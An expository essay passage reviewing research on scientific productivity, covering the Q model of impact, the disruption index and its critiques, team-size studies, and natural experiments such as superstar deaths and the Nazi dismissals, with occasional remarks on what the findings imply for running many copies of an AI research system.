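This looks like a lottery in which every paper is a ticket, but a lottery with identical tickets doesn't fit the data. Some physicists had consistently more successful papers than others who had written just as many. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed a model with two factors:

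impact = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the project, drawn from the same distribution for everyone, and Q is a personal factor that stays about the same throughout a career. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. Ranking physicists by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers.

Luck explains most of the differences between individual papers. On a logarithmic scale, where the product of luck (p) and the personal factor (Q) becomes a sum, the estimated variance is 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q. Luck therefore accounts for about 82% of the variation and the personal factor for 18%. This gives some support to the accumulation model, because a field needs many attempts if nobody can tell which paper will be the hit.

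Extra attempts add little, which supports the individual-insight model. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before the best of them can be expected to reach 30 citations. For a physicist with a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers can be expected to reach about 250. Writing twice as many papers would add about seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and just over 50 to the second's, an improvement of only 20 to 25% in each case, whereas doubling Q would double the impact of every paper.

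In the same model, if a thousand copies of a researcher with a Q of 1.2 wrote 100 papers each, their best paper would get roughly 180 citations, fewer than the best paper of a single researcher with a Q of 10. But in total, the copies' papers would get about 120 times as many citations as the single researcher's. The copies are therefore the better choice if a field advances through the sum of its results, while the single researcher is better if only the best result counts. This assumes that the copies work independently and don't learn from one another.

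It's also unclear what Q measures. It includes anything that raises the impact of all of a person's papers, which could include research taste, a rich laboratory, a famous university or a popular subfield. Sinatra and colleagues say they do not know where it comes from. A developer could copy Q along with the AI system if it is mostly ability, but not if it mostly reflects position, because a thousand copies could not all hold the same one. The sample also leaves out everyone who quit science early.

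A scientist can have a high Q and still be easy to replace. Hill and Stein found that proteins several teams raced to solve received more citations than others. A biologist who always worked on such proteins could have a very high Q even with a rival only a few months behind.

### The disruption index

Citation counts treat all influence alike, whether a paper supports earlier work or makes it obsolete. Funk and Owen-Smith (2012), in *A Dynamic Network Approach to Breakthrough Innovation*, proposed a measure for patents that separates the two, and other researchers soon applied it to scientific papers. This is the disruption index, also called the CD index. Its usual form sorts later papers into three groups:

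D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

N_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and N_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. For example, suppose paper F has two references, A and B, and eight later papers cite at least one of the three.

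| Later papers | What they cite | Group |
|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3, P4 | F only | i |
| P5 | F and A | j |
| P6, P7, P8 | A or B, but not F | k |

The index for F is (4 − 1) / 8, or 0.375. If P1 to P4 had cited A as well as F, it would be (0 − 5) / 8, or −0.625. F has five citations in both cases, but in the first it has largely replaced its sources, while in the second every paper that cites F also cites at least one of them. *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* (Gebhart and Funk, 2023) describes a disruptive paper as a bottleneck, because the shortest routes from later papers back to earlier ones run through it.

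The index does pick out some important work. Funk and Owen-Smith found that citations to older patents fell by 60% after a highly disruptive patent built on them. In research that Li and colleagues draw on, Nobel Prize-winning papers averaged 0.1 and breakthroughs nominated by scientists averaged 0.21, while 70% of all papers scored zero or below. Li and colleagues argue that the index mainly measures whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix displaced an incorrect triple-helix model of DNA that Linus Pauling and Robert Corey had published earlier that year. The index does not show whether anyone else was about to do the same, as Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling were.

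### Whether larger communities disrupt less

Science has grown enormously since 1945, but Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the average paper has become much less disruptive. If breakthroughs came in proportion to the number of researchers, the average should have stayed about the same. According to the preprint, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), the average disruptiveness index fell across all fields for both papers and patents. The fall was steepest in the early decades, and for patents it seemed to level off between 2000 and 2005.

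Johan Chu and James Evans suggested in 2021 that the size of fields might be part of the reason. They found that in very large fields, new papers tend not to displace old ones. Citations go increasingly to already well-known papers, perhaps because researchers who can't read everything fall back on works everyone recognises. Large fields are often also old, so age may explain some of the effect. Still, the finding complicates the accumulation model, since it suggests that a community can become too large to take in its own results. Evans has since argued for large societies of AI agents, which could read far more than people can.

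Some critics attribute the decline to changing citation habits. Papers now list more references than they used to, which pushes the index towards zero. If F had listed ten more references, and twelve more papers had cited one of those but not F, N_k would rise from 3 to 15 and F's score would fall from 0.375 to 0.15, even though its findings were the same. Petersen and colleagues controlled for such changes in papers from 1995 to 2015 and found that the remaining trend was "at the level of noise".

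Holst and colleagues attributed the decline to missing data. If a database had lost F's references, all five papers that cite F would belong to group i, and F would get the maximum score of 1. Many records of older papers have no references, so the decline might only reflect better record-keeping. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers that their database listed as having no references and found that 93 had some.

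Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the fault lay mainly in the critics' database, which included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers, 48 were also in the database Park and colleagues used for their original study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded. They still found that the average paper's score fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010 when they used a statistical model that Holst and colleagues designed to correct for the problem. That drop is almost as large as the difference between the scores of an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel Prize-winning one (0.131).

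*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the trend, most of which report a decline. Its co-authors include Park, Leahey and Funk, and many of the studies reuse the same few citation databases, so the list amounts to far fewer than 105 independent confirmations. The studies that avoid citations are more persuasive. One analysis of the wording of US patents found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. The long-run decline looks real, but Petersen and colleagues may still be right that little of it happened after 1995. Some young fields are exceptions. One study in the list found that AI research papers became more disruptive after 2014, though another found that AI patents had become less so.

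The total number of breakthroughs matters more for the value of extra researchers than a falling average. Wu and colleagues summarise an analysis of 41 million papers in which the share with a positive index fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Taken at face value, that would put the parallel-returns exponent λ for such papers close to zero, because many more scientists produced no more of them. The individual-insight model would predict this if the number of exceptional people had not grown.

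But the measure may limit how many papers can count as highly disruptive. A paper scores highly only if later authors stop citing what came before it, and a field can't replace its foundations every month, however many good ideas it has. A new technique that thousands of people use alongside older ones counts as consolidating, even if it is more valuable than most disruptive papers. The flat count is therefore weak evidence that extra scientists achieved nothing important.

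### Breakthroughs that two teams make

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the index also goes wrong when two teams make the same discovery. Suppose papers F and G report the same result, and 100 later papers cite both of them and nothing earlier. If neither cites the other, both score 1. If only F cites G, those 100 papers move from group i to group j in the calculation for F, and F's score drops to −1 while G's remains 1. If each cites the other, both score −1.

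This happens to famous discoveries. Two teams independently found the J/ψ particle in 1974, and their leaders shared a Nobel Prize for it, but a citation between the papers put one near the top of the disruption ranking and the other near the bottom. The same problem affects the papers that independently proposed the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some elementary particles get their mass. The index is therefore biased towards singletons. If someone used it to find breakthroughs and then counted how many had a second discoverer, the count would miss some of the multiples.

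Kim and colleagues' alternative uses embeddings to give each paper two positions in a mathematical space, one based on the work that led up to it and one based on the work that followed. The distance between the two positions measures how disruptive the paper was. The method uses indirect citation links as well as direct ones, so a single reference has much less effect. It can also find possible multiples, since two papers that report the same discovery should have almost the same positions.

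Kim and colleagues checked 80 highly cited papers that the method had flagged. Of these, 34 were independent multiples, while 30 belonged to pairs in which one team had split its discovery across two papers. Someone who relied on the citation pattern alone would have counted all 80 as multiples.

Like Ogburn and Thomas's list, the sample could include only breakthroughs with a near-twin, so the 34 out of 80, or about 43%, is not an estimate of how often breakthroughs are multiples.

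## What studies of research teams show

Most scientists now write their papers in teams, so a citation record seldom belongs to one person. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi measured this change using 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million US patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. The share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57% even in mathematics, which requires little equipment, so expensive equipment can't fully explain the change.

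Team papers also had a growing advantage in citations. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Self-citation explained only a small part of this. In the 1950s, a solo paper in these fields was more likely than a team paper to become one of the most cited, but by 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

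These figures are per paper and don't account for effort. In the 1990s, papers with two authors received 1.74 times as many citations as solo papers, or 0.87 times as many per author. If each author did as much work as a solo author, the pair would have collected more citations by writing one solo paper each. Citations would then grow as team size to the power of about 0.8, slightly less than proportionally. For papers with 1,000 citations, however, teams' 6.3-fold advantage is larger than the number of people on a typical team, so teams seem more productive per person if only the best results count. Both calculations are rough because nobody recorded how much work each author did.

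### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) attributes the growth of teams to the accumulation of knowledge. Inventors are born knowing nothing and must first learn what earlier inventors worked out, so each generation has more to learn. They can study for longer, which leaves them less time to invent, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

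Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to the history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. Faggin was essential because so few people had learned what he knew, so specialisation can make people hard to replace even when they aren't geniuses.

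Jones tested the idea on US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents. Among about 55,000 inventors whose birth dates he could find, the age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade. These inventors weren't a random sample, but the other two trends don't depend on their ages.

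Jones also compared fields by how many earlier patents a typical new patent built on. In fields where this number was higher, inventors were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but they were no older when they started. He argues that few people would enter a field that required many more years of study for the same income, so inventors in these fields study for about as long as everyone else and learn a narrower part of the subject.

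If this is right, each generation of researchers achieves less per person, which would help explain why productivity growth didn't accelerate in the twentieth century despite a huge increase in research staff. But the argument depends on people being unable to copy knowledge directly from one another, whereas developers can copy an AI model along with everything it knows. If people form teams mainly because nobody can learn enough alone, copies of a model that already knows many fields have less to gain from one another's knowledge, though they could still gain by dividing up the work.

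### Failures and breakthroughs

In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, Singh and Fleming (2010) looked separately at the best and worst of more than half a million patented inventions, and found that lone inventors produced more very poor inventions and fewer breakthroughs than teams. This is evidence against some researchers' argument that lone inventors have more failures but also more breakthroughs, because teams filter out their members' odder ideas. Singh and Fleming argue that teams screen out bad ideas more rigorously and have more knowledge to combine into good ones.

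This is evidence for the accumulation model, but it compares one team with one person. A research director with three people could also have them work on three separate inventions. Suppose each has a 4% chance of a breakthrough when working alone. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 11.5% (1 − 0.96³), so a three-person team would have to be nearly three times as likely as a lone inventor to produce a breakthrough just to match three people working separately. A company choosing between one team of agents and best-of-N faces the same comparison.

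The answer also depends on whether the work can be divided. Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, compared US utility patents, which cover how an invention works, with design patents, which cover how it looks. Working alone reduced the chance of a breakthrough for utility patents but not for design patents. They suggest that a product's appearance is hard to divide among several people. Lone inventors also did relatively better on utility patents when the invention was hard to divide, apparently because teams spent more effort on coordination.

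On these inventions, lone inventors who had previously collaborated could even outperform teams. A patent with one name on it may therefore reflect substantial contributions from earlier colleagues, which a comparison of solo and team patents does not count.

### Small teams and disruption

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, compared teams of different sizes on the disruption index, which is high when later authors cite a work without its sources. They could score about 24 million of the 42 million papers they collected, 2.5 million of the 5 million patents and 26,900 of the 16 million software projects. In all three groups, larger teams had lower scores. As team size increased from 1 to 50, the average paper's score fell by 70 percentiles.

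Solo papers were also much more likely than ten-author papers to be among the most disruptive 5%. Of solo papers, 8.6% were in this group, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers and the 5% expected if team size made no difference. Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* (2019) reported that solo authors were 72% more likely to be highly disruptive than teams of five, but the 72% compares solo papers with the 5% baseline. Ten-author papers did better on citations, with a 50% higher chance of being in the most-cited 5%.

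The pattern remained when Wu, Wang and Evans compared papers by the same person, so differences between the people in small and large teams don't fully explain it. It also held in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, the fields closest to AI research. Both publish mainly in conference proceedings, which the database left out, so it's unclear whether they are real exceptions.

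One reason for the pattern may be where teams look for ideas. Small teams cited older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes. James Evans told Physics World that small teams can't compete with large ones at extending existing work, which pushes them to explore elsewhere. If competition is the cause, a company that divided its agents into small teams wouldn't automatically get more disruptive research. Small size alone doesn't seem to be enough for human teams either, since among papers funded by major government agencies, those from small teams were no more disruptive than those from large teams.

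The main criticism is that larger teams list more references, which by itself lowers the index. Suppose each paper that cites a work has a 5% chance of also citing any given one of that work's references. About 60% of the citing papers will cite none of the references if the work has ten, but only 13% will if it has forty. If we ignore papers that cite only the references, the index is about 0.2 for the work with ten references and −0.74 for the work with forty, even if the two are equally original.

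*Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) replied that large teams are still less disruptive after controlling for the number of references, the number of citations and the period. It added that counting citations for only five years can make large teams look more disruptive, because small teams' work often takes a decade or more to have its full effect. But *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) examined about 60 million papers and reached the opposite conclusion. It reproduced the original pattern, but found that larger teams were more disruptive after it gave teams of every size the same distribution of reference counts. With a revised measure, this held in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s and for every citation window tested.

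The newer study answers the objection about short windows, but equalising references may remove part of what the index is meant to detect. Larger teams may list more sources because they build on more earlier work. The direction of the result depends on how researchers treat reference lists, so it's weak evidence that small teams are better at starting new lines of research.

### Distance and breadth

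Members of a team don't necessarily develop ideas together. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams based in one city with teams spread across several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. The share of papers with a positive disruption index fell from 28% for teams in one place to 22% for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. After they controlled for field, period, team size, individual authors and other factors, the shares were 20.4% and 19.5%. Most of the original difference therefore reflected who works remotely and what they work on, and the rest is still measured with the disputed index.

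Their evidence on who does what is stronger because it comes from authors' own statements in 89,575 papers. When the same scientist moved from a local team to a remote one, the chance that they helped conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the chance that they performed experiments hardly changed. In remote teams, two authors were also less likely to conceive the research together if one was much more highly cited than the other, a pattern that local teams did not show. A project with a large network of collaborators may therefore have many people doing the work but few contributing ideas.

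Lin, Frey and Wu think this is because early ideas are hard to put into words, so people need frequent contact to develop them. AI agents could have a similar problem if their messages omit much of what they have worked out. But a developer can give one agent another's full working record, which is impossible with people.

Risha, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist* whether a group of specialists can make up for a shortage of broadly skilled people. They divided science into 292 fields and counted a scientist as a specialist if at least half of their first-authored papers were in one field. The share of generalists fell from about 55% in the 1960s to 40% in the 2010s. In another version of the paper, the share fell from 49% to 36%.

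They then compared all-generalist teams with teams of specialists from different fields. The generalist teams were 31% more likely to write a paper in the most disruptive 5%, after controlling for team size, year and career age. The specialist teams' chance of writing such a paper fell from 5.5% to 4.3% as the number of fields they covered rose from three to ten, while the generalist teams' chance stayed about the same. In the other version, both kinds of team became less disruptive as they covered more fields, but the generalist teams remained more disruptive than the specialist teams.

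This suggests that it helps when one researcher knows several fields, as a broadly trained AI model does. However, Risha and colleagues didn't compare one generalist with a team of specialists, so they can't show that a generalist could replace the team. In the same analysis, each extra team member reduced the odds of a highly disruptive paper by 19%, so the generalists' advantage was about as large as the advantage of having one fewer member. If long reference lists distort the effect of team size, they might distort the effect of breadth too.

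### How members' records combine

If one exceptional person can carry a project, a team's results should depend mainly on its best member. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones tested this in 2019 with 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They estimated a citation score for each person from all their work, taking into account whom they had worked with, and asked how the members' scores combined to predict a team's citations. For two people with scores a and b, the formula is:

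team impact = B × [(a^ρ + b^ρ) / 2]^(1/ρ)

B is the general benefit of working as a pair, and ρ (rho) determines which member counts more. At ρ = 1, the part after B is the arithmetic mean of the two members' scores. It approaches the stronger member's score as ρ rises and the weaker member's as ρ falls. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that ρ was typically close to −1, which gives the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/a + 1/b).

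For example, take a pair with scores of 10 and 2, and leave out B:

| Members' scores | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 20 and 2 | 11 | 3.6 |
| 10 and 4 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under the harmonic mean, doubling the stronger member's score hardly helps, while doubling the weaker member's score raises the result by more than 70%. The stronger member, with a score of 10, would do better alone unless working as a pair at least tripled the result. Ahmadpoor and Jones did find a substantial benefit from teamwork, but it shrank as the difference between members grew.

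Under the harmonic mean, the combined results of several teams are also higher when people with similar scores work together. Two people with scores of 10 and two with scores of 2 could form two matched pairs, with results of 10 and 2, or two mixed pairs, with results of 3.3 each. The matched pairs total 12 and the mixed pairs less than 7. Scientists and inventors do tend to team up with people who have similar scores.

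Taken at face value, this is evidence against the idea that one genius can lift a group of ordinary researchers. Identical copies of an AI system would avoid the penalty, because they would all have the same score. But the formula describes which teams received more citations, and the pattern may have other causes. For example, a famous professor may give a new student a safe, minor project and save the best ideas for work with equally famous colleagues. The student's low score would then predict a modest paper even if the student did nothing to hold it back.

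### What selection hides

The professor's choice is an example of selection, which affects all these studies. Researchers choose their colleagues and projects, often at the same time, so a difference between teams may come from the people or the project rather than from the teamwork. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found, for instance, that generalists tend to collaborate with generalists and specialists with specialists. It also found that generalists are less likely to keep relying on the work they cited early in their careers, so teams of generalists and teams of specialists differ in their members' citation habits as well as their breadth.

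Comparing papers by the same author controls for lasting differences between people but not for differences between projects. Suppose a scientist has equal numbers of promising projects, which will get 30 citations each with or without colleagues, and ordinary ones, which will get 10 either way. If colleagues join 80% of the promising projects and 20% of the ordinary ones, the team papers will average 26 citations and the solo papers 14. Teams would appear to have an advantage of nearly 1.9 times, about what Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi found.

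Selection can also work the other way, making small teams look more disruptive even if adding a member doesn't make the work less disruptive. This would happen if scientists kept their most original ideas for themselves and called in colleagues for large, predictable projects. Controlling for field, year and author doesn't solve this, because databases don't record how promising or original an idea looked before anyone joined. None of these studies can therefore show the effect of adding a member to a particular team.

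## What happens when people or connections are lost

Because scientists choose their colleagues, comparisons between teams can't show what a colleague adds. But scientists don't choose when a colleague dies suddenly, a government dismisses one, or a war cuts off the journals they read. How their work changes afterwards is better evidence of how much the lost person or connection mattered. It is also better evidence than a citation, which shows only that an author acknowledged a source.

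Most studies of such losses compare two changes, a method called difference in differences:

effect = (change among those who suffered the loss) − (change among similar people who did not)

Suppose scientists who lose a colleague go from 10 papers a year to 9, while similar scientists whose colleagues survive go from 10 to 9.8 as they age. The loss then accounts for a fall of 0.8 papers a year, or 8%. This calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Researchers can check that the groups had similar trends before the loss, but they can't observe what would have happened without it.

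### Collaborators who lose a star

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010), the best-known study of this kind, followed US medical-school scientists whose eminent coauthor had died. It started from 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession, identified by funding, citations, patents and honours. Of these, 248 died at 67 or younger while still doing research. The study excluded 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated, leaving 112 who died suddenly. On average, the scientists who died were 57 and had 47 coauthors in the data.

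For 5,064 of those coauthors, Azoulay and colleagues found a matching scientist with a similar career whose own star coauthor was still alive. Relative to these matches, the bereaved coauthors' output fell by 8.2%, with each paper weighted by how often its journal gets cited. Excluding papers written with the star, the fall was about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and their output never recovered. When the economists assigned made-up death dates to the matched scientists' stars, they found no fall.

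An 8% loss is small for one coauthor, but across 47 coauthors it adds up to the output of nearly four people, or two and a half if we leave out papers the star coauthored. The star's own lost papers are in addition to that.

Interrupted projects can't explain most of the fall, because the average coauthor had last published with the star more than nine years before the death. The fall was not significantly larger for coauthors who had written ten or more papers with the star than for those who had written one or two. It was also no larger when the star had ties to the review panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. Working at the same institution as the star made no detectable difference either.

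The fall seems to have been larger for coauthors who worked on similar topics to the star. The estimates imply about 17% for the quarter whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and between 6 and 7% for the rest. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the fall itself, because the difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant and the study could not rule out that stars had helped their coauthors with journal editors.

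Coauthors of the most-cited quarter of stars lost about 11%, while coauthors of the other stars lost 3%. The individual-insight model would predict this difference, although the difference could be due to chance. The study includes no deaths of ordinary scientists, so it can't show how much smaller the effect of those deaths would have been.

### Outsiders who enter the star's field

The same deaths had a different effect on scientists outside the star's circle. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of 452 life scientists who died while still active, some suddenly and some after a long illness. They took the papers each star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. An algorithm found articles related to each paper by their keywords, titles and abstracts, without using citations or collaborations.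 The researchers treated each set of related articles as a subfield. For example, a 1998 paper in *Science* on yeast, from Ira Herskowitz's laboratory, had 72 related articles.

Each comparison subfield was built around a living star's paper, published in the same journal and year as the dead star's paper. One match for the Herskowitz paper was a study of hepatitis C by Alan Perelson. In all, 3,076 subfields had lost a star and 31,142 had not.

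After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers by people other than the star, the subfield lost about two of every 100 such papers and gained nearly eight. The measured net gain of 5.2% could be due to chance, but the non-collaborators clearly made up for the collaborators' decline, and did so within about five years.

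The increase was greatest among the most-cited papers:

| Eventual citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, though few were new to science. These scientists worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on literature from outside it. By the disruption index, their papers didn't make the older work obsolete.

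Few of the stars had formal power to keep outsiders out of their field. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on NIH review panels and another three had edited journals. But outsiders' papers increased by about 13% when the star who died was in the more-cited half of the sample, and by only 4% when the star was in the less-cited half. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Where the star's surviving collaborators sat on funding panels, outsiders' papers did not increase. These comparisons between types of field are only correlations, because the deaths are a natural experiment on the effect of losing a star, not on the effect of other differences between fields.

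The 2010 and 2019 results can both be true because the first tracks people and the second tracks topics. A living star gives collaborators ideas, which raises their output, but also makes the topic less attractive to everyone else. When the star dies, collaborators lose that source of ideas and the topic becomes more attractive to outsiders. Collaborators' papers in the star's subfield fell by more than twice as much as collaborators' total output. This suggests that some of them moved to other topics, although the two studies used different samples.

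The study does not show that science does better without its stars. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their papers in the star's field replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The subfields that gained most were also those where the star's research had already been losing momentum. A scientist who holds a field back late in their career may have created much of it earlier, and the study measures only what changes when that career ends.

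The results also don't show whether anyone made the discoveries the star would have made. Outsiders replaced the missing papers within about five years, but with different ideas. This is compatible with the rate of multiples, which implies a much longer wait for any particular discovery, typically decades.

A company running AI agents may find the two effects easier to separate. Agents have no careers to protect, so a developer can assign some of them to challenge the leading approach. But the gain in these fields came from people who had read different work than the star had. A thousand copies of one exceptional system would give every project a star, but might leave the field with too few outsiders.

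### Departments after the Nazi dismissals

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most German professors. By the end of 1934, universities had dismissed about 15% of their researchers. Waldinger's 2009 draft of *Peer Effects in Science* gives the figures as 13.6% of physicists, 13.1% of chemists and 18.3% of mathematicians. Those dismissed included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost many of their best people, while others lost nobody because they had no Jewish or politically suspect staff. Most of the vacancies stayed open for years.

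The draft compares scientists who kept their jobs in these two kinds of department, using records of everyone who taught the three subjects at Germany's 33 universities between 1925 and 1938. In the published version, Waldinger (2012) reports no sign that losing colleagues, even outstanding ones, lowered the output of those who stayed. In the draft, the result was the same when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism, such as theoretical physicists in the same department.

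According to the draft, however, losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, a result the published abstract doesn't mention. The loss affected only people who had written with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years, whereas in the American deaths old collaborations seemed to matter about as much as recent ones. The effect of the dismissals therefore looks more like the disruption of joint work, although Waldinger found some evidence of an effect beyond the joint papers.

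Both studies suggest that scientists learn from the people they work with, whether or not they share a building. But a dismissed physicist who found a post abroad could keep publishing, and former colleagues could still read the results. The German evidence therefore shows what happens when a colleague leaves the department, which is a smaller loss than a death.

The dismissals also harmed the departments themselves. In a later study, *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a reduction that persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. Losing stars did much more damage than losing other scientists, because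 stars are key to attracting other successful people.

On this evidence, a star is hard for a department to replace, even if the star's colleagues can work well alone. But much of the star's value came from helping to recruit other researchers, which an AI developer does not need because it can copy the first exceptional researcher it has.

### Science divided by the First World War

War can also break the connections between scientists while leaving most of the scientists in place. In 1914, the scientific world split into an Allied camp (Britain, France and later the United States) and a Central camp (Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria), according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the split by boycotting scientists from the Central countries.

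Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the war, but those who had relied on foreign research lost more of what they had been reading. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effect of being cut off from foreign research with the war's other effects on universities.

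The first group's productivity fell relative to the second's. Its members also introduced fewer new scientific words, including fewer that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Iaria and colleagues report that output fell most in absolute terms among the most prolific scientists. This is partly because they had been producing the most.

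This result supports the accumulation model, because scientists produced less when they couldn't build on other people's work. But a small share of that work seems to have mattered far more than the rest, which fits the individual-insight model. A community may need wide connections mainly so that everyone can reach the few results worth building on.

The titles of papers from the two camps also became less alike after communication between them was cut. If all scientists were searching the same fixed pool of ideas, the split should have led to more repetition, because neither side could see what the other had already found. Scientists apparently take their next question from what they have just read, so separate communities drift towards different topics. Similar titles indicate similar topics rather than identical discoveries, so the two sides may still have repeated each other in places.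 But in this case, isolation seems to have harmed science more through missing ideas than through repeated work.

A developer could read this as a reason to keep some groups of agents apart for a while, so that they explore different directions, and then let them exchange results. The experience of 1914 supports only the first half of that plan, and only for people. German and British scientists already differed in training and language before the war, whereas copies of one AI model start out the same.

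### Soviet mathematicians after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union instead connected researchers who had long been separated. For decades, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West, and the two communities came to specialise in different areas. After the collapse, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Many were eminent, and they brought ideas that few Americans knew.

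Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet work with those whose research did not. The first group's productivity fell. Its members became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. If new connections mainly spread ideas, this group should have gained most, since its members were best placed to use those ideas.

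The total output of the mathematicians already in America shrank, and the newcomers' work filled the gap. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly enlarged the "mathematics pie". If more researchers produced no more mathematics, the parallel-returns exponent λ would be zero.

But the supply of jobs and journal pages was also a limit. Universities did not create a post for every newcomer, and an established American who lost the competition for a job had less time for research, however many new ideas were in circulation. Borjas and Doran found that the effects in other countries depended partly on how closely each was connected to the world market for mathematical publications, which also suggests that competition mattered. And about 300 immigrants could hardly have made American mathematics much larger, even if each had added a full career's work and displaced nobody.

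The two historical cases are therefore consistent. The war cut scientists off from foreign ideas without giving them any more jobs at home, while the Soviet emigration brought both new ideas and new competitors. AI agents compete for computing power rather than professorships. If a company adds agents without adding chips for their experiments, the new agents' work may displace that of the old, as happened in America.

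### Talent that never reaches research

Counting only the loss of working scientists leaves out people who never became scientists. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, looked for them among former contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition in which the best school students from each country attempt six very hard problems. Because all contestants attempt the same problems, researchers can use their scores to compare the talent of students from rich and poor countries before their careers begin.

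Among these exceptional teenagers, each additional point out of 42 was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers in later life and 4.5% more citations. A contestant who scored ten points higher would be expected to publish roughly 30% more papers. But contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries who had the same scores.

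The first finding supports the view that differences in ability matter, even at the very top. A score at 17 is better evidence of ability than an established scientist's citation record because scientific fame can't have raised it, though good coaching may have. The second finding shows that the world uses only part of the ability it has. Some of the missing mathematicians may have done valuable work in engineering or finance, and nobody knows whether other people later proved the theorems that the missing mathematicians would have proved.

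Opening research to more people would therefore bring in more exceptional scientists, as Cole and Meyer's study of physics hiring also suggests. That argument doesn't apply to copies of a single AI system, because none of the copies will be a genius unless the original is.

### From single losses to thousandfold additions

These natural experiments offer little direct evidence on inequality among researchers, because most of them begin with people already known to be exceptional. They do show, most clearly in the war study, that the best work has an outsized effect on other researchers. Replaceability depends on what was lost. After a star scientist died, outsiders soon published new papers on the star's topics, but German departments did not recover from losing their scientists. None of the studies followed a particular discovery to see who made it in a lost scientist's place. The evidence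 is strongest on what researchers gain from one another. They benefit from coauthors and from access to leading research, but hardly at all from having good colleagues in the same department.

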